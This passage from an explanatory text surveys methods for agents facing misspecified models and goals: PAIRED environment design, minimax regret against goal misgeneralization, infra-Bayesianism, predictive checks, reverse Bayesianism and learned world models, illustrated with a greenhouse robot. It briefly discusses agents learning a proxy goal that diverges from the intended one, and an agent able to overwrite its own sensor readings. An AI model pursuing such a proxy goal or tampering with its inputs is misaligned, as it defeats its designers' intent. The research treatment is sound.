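One way to make an agent robust is to choose its training environments according to how it currently behaves. Dennis and colleagues propose a method that does this, called PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design). The designer supplies an environment with some settings left open, such as the wall positions in a maze, and PAIRED chooses those settings.

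Two alternatives are to choose the training environments at random or to choose the worst ones for the agent. Random walls rarely form anything like a maze. Worst-case training tends to produce mazes with no route to the goal, from which the agent learns nothing. The worst-case rule can also reject an excellent policy because of a trivial risk. Suppose one policy scores 0 in both of two environments, while another scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second. The worst-case rule selects the policy that always scores 0. Minimax regret selects the other, because its largest regret is 1, compared with 100 for the policy that always scores 0.

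PAIRED trains three neural networks together: the protagonist, which is the agent the designer wants; the antagonist, a second agent that attempts the same tasks; and a generator that builds the environments. Each round has the following steps:

1. The generator builds an environment. In the maze experiments, it places the agent, then the goal, then the obstacles one at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each make several attempts at it.
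3. The program estimates the protagonist's regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. The training updates the protagonist to reduce this number, and the antagonist and generator to increase it.

The generator gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents fail, so it has to find mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. If quick solutions score higher, the generator does best with the easiest maze of this kind, so the difficulty rises gradually as the protagonist improves. In the greenhouse, the generator would choose θ = 0.2 for a robot that watered too often and θ = 0.6 for one that waited too often.

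Dennis and colleagues prove that if the three networks reach an equilibrium, and the antagonist and generator are jointly a best response to the protagonist, then the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy. They don't prove that training reaches such an equilibrium, and they note that training several agents together may not converge.

They tested the method on layouts that the agents had never seen, with five training runs and ten attempts per run. All the training methods transferred well to the easier layouts, though worst-case training did noticeably worse on one of them. The gap was larger on harder layouts, including two that a person had designed:

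| Training environments | Solved the Labyrinth | Solved the Maze |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0% | 0% |
| Worst-case | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

PAIRED did clearly better than the alternatives but still failed most of the time. In another test, the generator applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the researchers removed the limits on those forces, worst-case training drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of the run, while PAIRED kept the task solvable.

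### Finding the cases where two goals differ

High-regret environments may also help prevent goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study a simulated mouse that should find cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so the mouse may learn to go to that corner rather than to the cheese.

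Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is outside the corner in 0.5% of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.005 on average. If training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may never correct this mouse, which could then fail in nearly every maze where the cheese had moved. A generator that selected mazes with high regret would concentrate on those where the mouse fails. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training brings the largest regret within ε of the minimum, the policy loses at most ε on average in any later mix of those mazes. This version of the theorem assumes that the agent can see the whole maze.

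The proof also assumes that training can produce the rare mazes and that the reward is correct in them. It wouldn't help the greenhouse designer who wrote a loss of 2 for a dry bed when the true loss was 3, because training would measure regret with the wrong loss.

The experiments covered three simple grid environments and two successors to PAIRED. One, PLR⊥, stores environments in which the agent has high regret and trains the agent on them again. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the stored environments. Random training reliably taught the intended goal only when the two goals required different behavior in about 10% of training environments, or about 1% in the easiest of the three tasks. When the researchers gave ACCEL the exact best score for each environment, it learned the intended goal in all three tasks, even when the goals required different behavior in only one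 environment in 100,000.

Designers usually don't know the best possible score in an environment. Without it, the methods used the highest score the agent had achieved there. This worked badly in a task where the agent collected keys to open chests. The agent rarely scored well by chance in the environments that separated the goals, so the estimates of regret were misleading and ACCEL did worse than random training. A regret-based method can therefore miss the environments that matter most if designers don't know the best possible score in them and the agent has never come close to it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also show that worst-case training can fail to prevent goal misgeneralization when some environments allow only low scores.

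### Learning from hypotheses that leave things out

The methods above need a set of possibilities that contains the truth. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed, is an attempt to let an agent learn when it can't fully describe its environment. In ordinary Bayesian learning, each hypothesis gives a probability for everything the agent might observe. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions. In the greenhouse, one such hypothesis is "the chance of dry soil is between 0.4 and 0.48 every night". This could be true even if the designer knew nothing about how the weather, the vents and the plants moved the chance within that range.

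The sets are usually credal sets, meaning they are closed and contain every mixture of their members. The agent chooses the policy with the best expected result under the worst distribution in the set. Some hypotheses predict very little. In one family of models in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), each situation has one recommended action. If the agent takes that action, the model guarantees a minimum average for the sum of the reward and a score for the next state. It predicts nothing about other actions.

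Updating such a hypothesis is harder than applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set. Suppose a fair coin decides which bed the greenhouse robot looks after. On heads, it gets its usual bed, and on tails, it gets one with a broken valve, where it can do nothing. The wind is either easterly or westerly, and the robot has no probability for either. An east wind dries the usual bed with probability 0.6 and never dries the other. A west wind dries the usual bed with probability 0.2 and always dries the other.

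| Plan for heads | Average loss in an east wind | Average loss in a west wind | Worst average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Water | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wait | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Before the toss, the best plan is to wait if the coin lands heads. But if it does land heads and the robot now considers only its usual bed, waiting could lose 1.2 while watering loses 1, so the robot abandons the plan and waters.

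Infra-Bayesianism avoids this reversal by keeping an extra number, called an offset, for each distribution. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) calls the probability part and the offset together an "a-measure". In the example, the offset is tails' contribution to the average loss, which is 0 for an east wind and 1 for a west wind. The robot still weights the loss from the usual bed by the 0.5 probability of heads, then adds the offset. The totals are the same as in the table, so the robot keeps to its plan.

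The main theoretical results concern regret. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) looks for algorithms that guarantee an upper limit on expected regret whichever hypothesis in a given class is true. "Regret" has a weaker meaning here than for PAIRED. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) explains that the agent has to learn which set is correct, but its regret is measured only against the worst-case value of the true hypothesis.

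The difference matters in the greenhouse. Suppose the true hypothesis is that the chance of dry soil is between 0.4 and 0.55 every night, and the actual chance is always 0.45. Waiting could lose 1.1 under this hypothesis, so the best guaranteed loss is 1, from watering. A robot that watered forever would have no regret by this measure, though it would lose 0.1 more each morning than if it waited. If the agent also had the true hypothesis that the range was 0.4 to 0.48, waiting would have a guaranteed loss of 0.96, and watering forever would have regret. The guarantees are therefore only as useful as the most informative true hypothesis in the class. They also don't ensure that a computer can run the algorithm in a reasonable time.

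### When the set is wrong or too wide

A designer who specifies a set of possibilities still assumes that the truth is in it. If θ were 0.7, the minimax-regret robot with a range of 0.2 to 0.6 would wait and lose 0.4 more than necessary each morning, twice the maximum it had calculated. Infra-Bayesianism makes this kind of error less likely because a hypothesis can be true without being complete, but its guarantees still require at least one hypothesis to be true.

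A designer can widen the range to be safe, but the robot may then become too cautious or have no basis for a choice. With a range of 0 to 1, the worst-case robot always waters, which loses 0.6 more than necessary each morning if θ is really 0.2. The minimax-regret robot has no basis for choosing, because both actions have a maximum regret of 1. Even this range doesn't cover mistakes in other parts of the model, such as the loss from a dry bed.

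Van Oosten and Wang propose a separate allowance for misspecification, based on KL divergence. Suppose a robot has settled on θ = 0.6 and allows for any value whose KL divergence from 0.6 is at most 0.05. Its range is about 0.44 to 0.75, which includes the true value of 0.45. But under the worst-case rule the robot plans for 0.75, so it still waters every morning and loses the same 0.1.

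## Detecting and repairing a wrong formulation

Allowing for misspecification can make an agent more cautious, but it doesn't show whether the model is wrong. The agent's confidence doesn't show this either. The greenhouse robot with two candidate values became almost certain that θ = 0.6, even though only 45 of 100 nights were dry.

### Checking predictions against data

A predictive check compares the model with the data. The designer or the robot picks a summary of the data, such as the number of dry nights, and works out how much that summary would vary if the model were true. If the model would rarely produce the observed value, the model is probably wrong.

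| Hypothesis | Expected dry nights in 100 | Standard deviation | Where 45 lies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| θ = 0.2 | 20 | 4.0 | 6.3 standard deviations above |
| θ = 0.6 | 60 | 4.9 | 3.1 standard deviations below |

If θ were 0.6, the probability of 45 or fewer dry nights in 100 would be less than 1 in 500. The check therefore rejects both values, including the one the robot is sure of.

A check can find only errors that affect the summary the designer chose to compute. Suppose the first 60 nights were all dry and the next 40 all moist. The number of dry nights is exactly what θ = 0.6 predicts, so counting them would not reveal a problem. Counting the switches between dry and moist would, because independent nights should produce about 48 switches and there was only one.

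The amount of data matters too. If 45% of nights are dry, the expected gap between the count and the prediction of 0.6 reaches two standard deviations after about 43 nights. By then the robot's odds in favour of 0.6 are already about 130 to 1, so it becomes confident before the check can show that it shouldn't be. With enough data, on the other hand, a check will reject models that are wrong but harmless. A robot that believed θ was 0.44 would make the right choice every morning, but after about 10,000 nights it too could expect a gap of two standard deviations. (A robot that repeats the check every morning needs a stricter threshold, because even a correct model will eventually cross a fixed one by chance.)

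### When the agent's actions choose the data

These checks assume that the agent keeps receiving data. In the version of the greenhouse where the sensor works only on mornings when the robot waits, two dry readings at the start make the robot water forever, so it collects no more readings. Two dry nights in a row are not unusual if θ is 0.6, since they happen 36% of the time, and the check has no further data to test.

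*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) gives a starker invented example. A tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day because it believes the sun won't rise otherwise. The tribe's model and the correct one both predict that the sun will rise after the ritual. They differ only in what they predict for a day without it, and the tribe never risks skipping it. Every prediction the tribe tests is correct, so no check on the data it collects could expose the mistake.

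An agent can get the missing data by sometimes choosing an action that its model rates as worse. If the greenhouse robot waited on one morning in ten, chosen at random, it would have 43 readings after about 430 mornings. By the robot's calculation, waiting would add 0.2 to its losses each time, or 8.6 in total, though at the true value of θ it would save 0.1 each time. The greenhouse designer could easily accept that loss. The tribe would have to risk what it believes would be the end of daylight, and agents that operate dangerous equipment may have good reason to refuse similar tests.

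### Corrections that no goal explains

A person's behaviour can sometimes expose a wrong goal, which readings can't do. Milli and colleagues suggested treating orders that a robot's model can't explain as a sign that the model lacks some feature. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) turned a similar idea into a method and tested it with people guiding a robot arm.

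Their robot represents each possible goal as a set of weights w on features of its path, such as the cup's distance from the table. It assumes that a person demonstrates a path with probability

P(path | w, β) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the path under w)

As in inverse reward design, β measures how reliably the person acts on the goal. Robots usually treat β as a fixed number, but Bobu and colleagues have the robot infer it along with the weights. If some goal explains the demonstration well, that goal and a high β become likely. If no goal does, the demonstration looks random under all of them, and only a low β is plausible.

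In an invented example, a robot considers two possible goals and three paths, A, B and C. Path A has a cost of 0 under the first goal and 1 under the second, path B has the reverse, and path C has a cost of 1 under both. The robot starts with both goals equally likely, and β equally likely to be 0 or 5. If a person demonstrates A twice, the robot assigns 81% probability to the first goal with a β of 5. If the person instead demonstrates C once, the robot assigns 98% to a β of 0, which indicates that neither goal explains the demonstration, and it learns nothing about which goal is right.

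Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot could represent three features: efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop.

| What people tried to do | Could the robot represent it? | What the robot inferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep away from the laptop | Yes | The right goal with high confidence, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
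| Keep away from their own body | No | No particular goal, with low confidence |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | Sometimes the laptop goal, with high confidence |
| Keep close to the table | Yes | No clear goal from a single demonstration, but the right one from all 12 |

In the third case, some paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, so a wrong goal explained them well. In the fourth, people lowered the cup gradually, but the robot's model rated it best to move the cup down to the table at once, so the robot interpreted sensible demonstrations as careless. Both errors are hard to avoid, because a low β can mean either that the goal is missing or that the person is clumsy. Bobu and colleagues expect robots with more possible goals to make the first error more often, because they can explain almost any single input with one of those goals.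 Such a robot would then need many varied demonstrations to discover that no single goal explains them all.

For corrections, where a person pushes the arm as it moves, the robot has to judge each push immediately. Bobu and colleagues estimate β from how efficient the push was:

β = k ÷ (2λ × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the actual push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push, and λ is the weight on effort. Suppose the robot represents only height. If a person pushes 1 unit down and 3 sideways, the difference in the brackets is 9, because the sideways force doesn't affect height. If the person pushes 1 unit down and only 0.3 sideways, the difference is 0.09, so the estimate of β is 100 times as high. The robot then learns from a push in proportion to the probability that one of its features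 explains the push. The researchers used earlier pushes, where they knew what each person was trying to correct, to work out how β relates to this probability.

Bobu and colleagues compared this robot with one that learned from every push, in a study with 12 new participants. The two methods did equally well in the two tasks where the robot could represent what people were correcting. In the other two tasks, the new method stayed significantly closer to the desired path. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes with the new method. But they didn't rate it significantly better at doing the task as they wanted, understandably, since a robot that ignores a correction it can't interpret still hasn't learned what the person wanted. Bobu and colleagues suggest that in shared tasks the robot could stop and ask instead.

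### Possibilities that the agent can't represent

To use the answer, the robot may need a feature or state that it doesn't have. A possibility it can't represent is different from one it treats as unlikely or impossible. The greenhouse robot may give a stuck probe a probability of 1%, which ordinary updating can raise. It may give θ = 0.45 a probability of zero, even though it can represent that value. And if its only soil states are dry and moist, it can't represent a waterlogged bed at all. *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014) calls people unaware of an event when they can't describe it using the states in their own model.

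In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2010) work out how beliefs could change when such possibilities come to light. They build states from actions and consequences, with each state specifying what every action would lead to. With two actions, watering and waiting, and two consequences, a healthy bed and a dry one, there are four conceivable states. How this list changes depends on what is discovered.

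| Discovery | Karni and Vierø's example | In the greenhouse | Effect on the states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A new consequence | Syphilis reaches Europe | A bed can be waterlogged | Four states become nine |
| A new action | Financiers invent option trading | The robot can open a drain | Each state splits in two, making eight |
| A new link | Standing water turns out to spread yellow fever | A blocked pipe can leave a watered bed dry | A state that seemed impossible becomes possible |

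The yellow fever example comes from the French attempt to build the Panama Canal. Hospital doctors stood the bed legs in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes carrying the disease bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the water and the fever but ruled out a connection between them.

### Keeping old beliefs when the model grows

When evidence rules out some possibilities, ordinary Bayesian updating redistributes their probability among the rest in proportion to what each already had. Karni and Vierø call their rule "reverse Bayesianism" because it shifts probability from old possibilities to new ones. Each old possibility loses the same proportion of its probability, so the ratios among them stay the same.

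After one dry night, the greenhouse robot assigns probability 0.25 to θ = 0.2 and 0.75 to θ = 0.6. Suppose the designer adds θ = 0.45 with probability 0.2. The probabilities of the two old values drop to 0.2 and 0.6, still in the ratio 1 to 3, and updating continues as usual. If 45 of the next 100 nights are dry, the robot will put a probability of about 97% on θ = 0.45 and correctly wait. Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. The main assumption linking the old situation to the new is that a person's ranking of gambles with known odds doesn't change when new actions or consequences appear.

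The rule doesn't determine how much probability a new possibility should get. More seriously, a discovery can change what the old evidence means. Suppose the robot has a single probe, which it assumes is always right, and sees ten moist mornings in a row. Its odds for 0.2 over 0.6 rise to 1,024 to 1. The designer then points out that the probe could be stuck at "wet". If the robot splits each value of θ into a case with a working probe and a case with a stuck one, and keeps the old ratio between the values, the odds stay at 1,024 to 1. But a robot that had allowed a 1% chance of a stuck probe from the start would now have odds of only about 11.5 to 1, because a stuck probe would have produced the same readings whatever θ was.

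The robot could avoid the error by keeping the ratio only for the cases with a working probe. But to know that, it has to work out what its past readings would have meant under each new possibility. Recalculating from the readings can give a very different result from keeping the old ratios, even when the designer adds only one value. Suppose the designer adds θ = 0.45 after the first 100 nights, when the robot is almost certain of 0.6. If the new value simply gets a probability of 10%, the robot's estimate of the chance of dry soil is 0.585, and it keeps watering. If the robot instead recalculates from its stored readings, as though 0.45 had had a probability of 10% from the start, it becomes about 96% sure of 0.45 and waits. Keeping the old ratios is therefore more useful when the agent no longer has its old data, or when the data provide no evidence about the new possibility.

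Some agents might also expect discoveries that they can't yet describe. Karni and Vierø (2014) extend their theory to people who give some probability to finding an unknown consequence, and some value to whatever it turns out to be. Halpern and colleagues use a similar idea to give agents a reason to experiment. They value an action a at

ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (its ordinary expected value)

where ξ(a) is the agent's estimate of the chance that the action will produce a surprise, and v* is the value of being surprised. Suppose the greenhouse robot with the part-time sensor is certain that θ is 0.6, but sees a 5% chance of a surprise if it waits and none if it waters. Leaving later mornings out of the ordinary value, it will wait if v* is above 2.8. Nothing in its model can supply v*, which has to be a guess about a discovery that the model has no place for.

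### Adding missing variables and actions

In *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, Innes and Lascarides (2019) built an agent that adds to its task model by asking an expert. A factored decision process describes each state by the values of several variables, such as whether it is raining and whether the robot has an umbrella. The agent starts with only some of the variables and actions and can discover the rest in three ways.

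- **Better actions.** If the agent has been doing badly, the expert may point out that a different action would have been better in the last step. That action may be one the agent had never heard of.
- **Conflicting advice.** The expert might say that watering was better on Monday and that waiting was better on Tuesday. If the two mornings look the same to the agent, it asks what was different, and the expert names a variable, such as whether the vents were open.
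- **Unexplained rewards.** If the agent gets different rewards in what looks like the same state, it asks for a variable that affects the reward.

The expert never has to describe the whole task. Innes and Lascarides considered giving the agent unlimited unnamed hidden states instead. But an agent can't easily ask a person about an unnamed variable, and existing methods of this kind didn't cover new actions.

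A new action is easy to add, because the agent has no past experience of it and can start with a blank model. A new variable is harder to add, because an agent that has just learned about the vents can't go back and see whether they were open last month. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (2018) also assumes this. Innes and Lascarides therefore discard the old counts but use the beliefs formed from them to build a new prior. Each old belief about what affects a variable keeps 90% of its probability, and the other 10% goes to a version of that belief that includes the new variable.

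Suppose the greenhouse robot is 80% sure that soil moisture depends on watering and 20% sure that it depends on nothing. After the robot learns about the vents, it assigns 72% to watering alone, 18% to nothing, 8% to both watering and vents, and 2% to vents alone. The probabilities of the two old explanations stay in a ratio of 4 to 1, as in Karni and Vierø's rule. A separate setting controls how many observations the old beliefs are equivalent to.

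Innes and Lascarides prove that the agent's average shortfall from the best policy eventually falls to the level that the expert tolerates. The proof assumes that every missing variable matters to the best policy and that this policy always finishes the task. They tested the agent on two standard problems:

| Problem | Combinations of state and action | What the agent knew at first |
| --- | --- | --- |
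| Coffee Robot: buy coffee and deliver it | 256 | One of 4 actions and one of 6 variables |
| Factory: shape, paint and join two parts | 774,144 | 4 of 14 actions and one of 14 variables |

The agent learned the best behaviour in both, and it learned faster than a version that discarded its beliefs after each discovery. A more tolerant expert typically never told the coffee robot about the umbrella, because getting one improved the robot's results only slightly. A designer might well accept that omission.

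The expert in this work knows the complete true model and never makes a mistake. Without that assumption, conflicting advice could mean that the expert was wrong, not that a variable is missing. The method is therefore a way to pass on a correct model in small pieces, which is valuable if someone has one. The greenhouse designer, who doesn't know θ, would be a poor expert. Innes and Lascarides leave fallible experts for later work.

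### Replacing the whole model

Sometimes an agent has to replace its explanation rather than add to it. Halpern and colleagues illustrate this with a story from colonial India, where a governor offered a bounty for dead cobras. People began breeding cobras to collect it, some escaped, and the number of snakes rose. In the formal version, the governor expects a value of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, but gets −5. His model gives this result a probability of zero, so he switches to a model that includes breeding and withdraws the bounty.

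Bayes' rule can't make this change, because it requires dividing by the probability of the evidence, which is zero. Halpern and colleagues give the agent a conditional probability system, which specifies in advance what it would believe after any event, including events it considers impossible. They intend this to describe how someone would react, and don't suppose that the governor has a second theory in mind. An engineer building such an agent would have to supply the second theory, or a way of finding one.

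Revision is also very hard to trigger, because the agent must observe something that its models rule out. The greenhouse robot would never revise its model in this way, since any sequence of dry and moist nights is possible under both 0.2 and 0.6. Halpern and colleagues describe an agent with the same problem. It believes that one of two actions succeeds 75% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which. In fact, both succeed 50% of the time, and the agent switches between them forever without seeing anything that its models rule out. A predictive check on the success rates would reject both models, so the agent could use such a check to decide when to fall back on its reserve beliefs.

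A designer can prepare for some failures by supplying several complete task models. In a multiple-model Markov decision process, the models may have different states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, and an algorithm balances their use. For a greenhouse robot, one model might include only dry and moist soil, while another might also include waterlogged soil and a drain. The robot could compare the two by how well they predict readings from the sensor they share. But if one model gives a dry bed a penalty of 2 and the other gives it 3, the robot cannot tell from the readings which to follow. All the models may also be wrong, so the robot still needs a check that does more than rank them.

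### Carrying the goal into a new model

An improved description of the environment can leave the goal undefined. A reward defined only for dry and moist soil assigns no value to a state added to the model later. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and entities a model uses. For example, a designer might define a goal in terms of the movement of atoms, and the agent might then adopt a quantum model in which atoms aren't basic objects.

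De Blanc's proposal is to translate each new state into the old ones. The translation gives, for each new state, a probability for every old state, and the value of the new state is the average of the old values:

new value of s = Σ φ(s′ | s) × old value of s′

To find φ, the method also constructs a translation in the opposite direction and adjusts both until each model, through the translations, predicts the other's transitions and sensor readings as closely as possible. De Blanc measures the mismatch by KL divergence.

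His example is an agent in a corridor. It believes that the corridor has four cells, and it wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best translation from ten runs of a simple search was, after rounding:

| New cell | Corresponding old cell |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
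| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The right-hand end keeps its value of 1 and every other cell has a value of 0, as desired. If the designer had instead given the old cells values of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new cells would have values of about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states and unchanged sensors and actions, and the computation is impractical for large models. The search can also stop at a poor translation, so he ran it several times.

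More fundamentally, matching behaviour doesn't always preserve what the designer cares about. Suppose the greenhouse robot adds waterlogged soil to its model, and a waterlogged bed produces the same "wet" reading as a moist one. The translation would match waterlogged soil to moist soil, because matching it to dry soil would make the predicted readings wrong. Waterlogging would then carry no penalty, even if it killed the plants. The old reward doesn't distinguish waterlogged soil from moist soil, so translating it can't determine whether waterlogging should be penalised.

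In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) avoids tying the goal to a particular list of states. The designer writes a description of what matters, which might include text, pictures or measurements, and the agent looks for something in its learned model that fits. If the agent later improves its model, it can match the description against the new version.

In one of Hibbard's examples, the environment has three true-or-false variables that follow a regular pattern, with a 1% chance of an error at each step. The agent has readings of two of them and is rewarded for correctly guessing "the environment variable that is not observed". It first learns the pattern, then finds the third variable in its model and uses the readings to estimate that variable's value. The agent could also overwrite its own readings, but Hibbard shows that it won't, because its guesses would get worse. This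 protection depends on the environment being partly unpredictable. If the pattern never had errors, an agent that had learned it would no longer need accurate readings.

The match can fail if the model contains nothing that fits the description, or several things that do. Hibbard says that an agent with no match may fail, or may keep learning to try to find one. He expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that work, but doesn't explain how matching would work outside his simple examples. In the greenhouse, "the plants are healthy" would cover waterlogging if the robot's model tracked plant health. If the model tracked only soil, the description would match nothing. If it tracked leaf colour and root growth separately, the robot might choose leaf colour and ignore the roots.

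## Agents that learn their own problem formulation

Hibbard's agent learns a model of the world, then looks for the designer's goal in that model. Many newer agents learn most of their task model, including which states to distinguish and sometimes what counts as success.

Designers want agents to learn their own problem formulation because designers can't foresee every task. The greenhouse designer knew that the robot would look after one bed, so they could list the states and actions in advance. A company that sells an agent for any job on any customer's computer can't do that. Even an agent that enlarges a supplied model, like Innes and Lascarides's, needs someone to write the first version.

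*Open Ended Intelligence* (Weinbaum and Veitas, 2015) makes a more radical argument. It criticises Legg and Hutter's well-known definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, for taking the goal and the environment as given. Defining a goal already defines a problem, and Weinbaum and Veitas think that general intelligence starts earlier, when the problem takes shape. They add that a universal goal would be absurd, because whatever the agent did to achieve one part of it would work against another. Their argument is a good reason to study how agents form problems, but it is weaker as advice to designers, who build agents for particular purposes. Designers may want an agent to work out everything else about a task, but they don't want it to choose its purpose freely.

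### How much a good representation saves

A task model can be correct and still make a problem needlessly hard. Saul Amarel showed this in 1968 with the puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on a bank that has any missionaries. If you keep track of each person and the boat separately, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible situations. But it makes no difference which missionary or cannibal is where, so you only need to know how many of each are on one bank and where the boat is. The same puzzle then has only 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 situations to search, of which 20 are safe.

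People seem to simplify problems like this before they plan. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, use the word "construal" for the part of a task that someone takes into account. In their theory, the value of a construal c is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

Here π_c is the plan that looks best under the construal, U(π_c) is how well that plan works in the real task, and |c| is the number of causes and effects in the construal. Dennis similarly judges a specification by the result of acting on it, but Ho and colleagues also penalize its length.

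In one experiment, 161 people moved a dot through 12 mazes, each with seven obstacles in plain view. Each step carried a penalty of 1, so under the theory, an obstacle was worth considering only if that saved more than about one step. After each maze, people rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The theory predicted fairly well which of the 84 obstacles they would notice.

A further experiment tested whether people simply remember whatever was near their route. The 78 participants navigated mazes where some obstacles were far from the best route but still important for planning, for example because they blocked a tempting alternative. They then saw two obstacles and had to pick the one that had been in the maze. The theory predicted both their accuracy and their confidence, even after the researchers controlled for the answers of 88 people who had only looked at the mazes and 80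 who had followed someone else's route without planning it.

The theory identifies the best simplification but doesn't explain how people find it. To make their predictions, Ho and colleagues planned with every possible subset of the obstacles and tried each plan in the full maze, which would be far more work than planning once with all seven obstacles. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes a process that takes less work. A person begins to simulate a plan, the simulation guides where they look next, and they add an object only when they see that it might matter. The paper's model makes useful predictions while representing only a few of the objects. People in these experiments can always look at the maze again, but an artificial agent often has no complete version of the task to consult, so it has to learn from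 experience which details it can leave out.

### Models that predict reward

One way to learn a task model is to train neural networks to predict only what the agent needs for planning. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, gives MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, as an example. It learns to predict rewards, values and good actions without reconstructing everything it observes. It works as follows:

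1. A network turns recent observations into a list of numbers, called the hidden state.
2. Given a hidden state and a possible action, another network predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
3. A further network estimates the total future reward from any hidden state and suggests promising actions.
4. The agent uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of actions, then makes a move in the real game.
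5. Training adjusts the networks so that their predictions fit the rewards and results that followed, and their suggestions fit the actions that the search preferred.

Nobody specifies what the hidden state should represent. In the greenhouse, the system would learn to ignore the colour of the flowerpots, because colour has no effect on reward. But it could also ignore waterlogging if moist and waterlogged soil earn the same reward and waterlogging doesn't affect later rewards, since nothing in training would then lead the networks to separate the two. If a designer later added a penalty for waterlogging, the robot might have to relearn its states as well as its goal. A mistake in the reward can therefore also distort this kind of model's description of the environment.

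Ha and Schmidhuber's world model instead learns a compressed version of the observations. It could track waterlogging that the reward left out, provided the sensors detected it, but it might also waste capacity on flowerpots. In both designs, people still supply the sensors, actions, reward, network architecture and training experience.

### World models written as programs

A language model can also write the task model as a program. According to Rodionov, a system called WorldCoder builds a Python model of its environment from experience, uses it to plan, and revises it when it conflicts with what happened. A program can express almost any rule, such as that the soil dries on 45% of nights, or that it dries after hot days when the vents are open. The designer can also read the program, unlike a hidden state.

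Rodionov's own agent checks its program by replay. It starts the program from the beginning of a recorded game, feeds in the actions it took, and compares each predicted screen with the recorded one. Every cell of a 64 by 64 grid has to match. A mismatch shows that the program is wrong and at which step it failed. If the agent can't explain some visual detail, it can override the prediction there, but the check reports each override as a warning.

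A perfect match only shows that the program fits the past, as Rodionov points out. Suppose that in another greenhouse the soil dries after every hot day and never after a cool one. For two weeks, the vents happen to be open on the hot days and closed on the cool ones. A program in which open vents dry the soil and one in which heat does will both match the record perfectly, and neither is simpler. The robot can find out which is right by closing the vents on a hot day, but not by replaying the old record.

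Exact replay also works only if nothing happens by chance. In the original greenhouse, a program could reproduce 100 nights exactly only by including a list of the 45 dry ones, and that list would be useless for predicting the next night. The correct program gives every night a 45% chance of being dry and will almost never reproduce the record. In an environment like this, the agent has to compare programs by how probable each makes the data, then run a predictive check on the best one.

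The designer of such an agent supplies the observations, the actions, the programming language and the instruction to keep a model. For the version with replay, Rodionov also supplied templates that divide the program into four parts: the rules for how the state changes, the starting state, the code that draws the screen and a planner.

### Translating a request into a planning problem

Some systems use a language model only to set up the problem and leave the planning to conventional software. In LLM+P, as Rodionov describes it, a language model translates a written description of the starting state and the goal into formal notation, and a classical planner then looks for a solution. The domain model, which lists the possible actions, the conditions for using them and their effects, must be supplied separately.

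The advantage is that any plan the planner finds achieves the written goal under the written rules, but the written goal can be wrong. Suppose the greenhouse has four beds. Beds 1 and 3 are dry, and bed 3 contains seedlings. The designer asks the robot to water the dry beds but leave the seedlings alone until someone has checked them. If the language model writes the goal as "every bed is moist", the planner will correctly return the shortest plan, which is to water beds 1 and 3. It can't detect the mistake, because the problem it received contains nothing about seedlings.

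Some translation errors are easy to catch. The planner will reject a goal that breaks the rules of the notation, and it will fail to find a plan if the language model has left out something essential. But if an error produces a different, solvable problem, the planner can solve that problem instead. So for requests that the agent can carry out, the share of translations that the planner solves is only an upper limit on the share that are correct. As with *Specula*'s software models, the language model can leave out something important, but here it has no code to check its translation against. Designers could read the formal goal before the robot acts, but they would have to know the notation or trust another translation.

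### Games without instructions

In all three methods, someone usually tells the agent what to aim for. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests whether agents can find the rules and the goal unaided. The agent sees a grid and can take a few actions, but no one tells it what they do or how to complete each level. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no prior knowledge solved all 135 environments.

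The score for each level that the agent completes is

(human actions ÷ agent's actions)²

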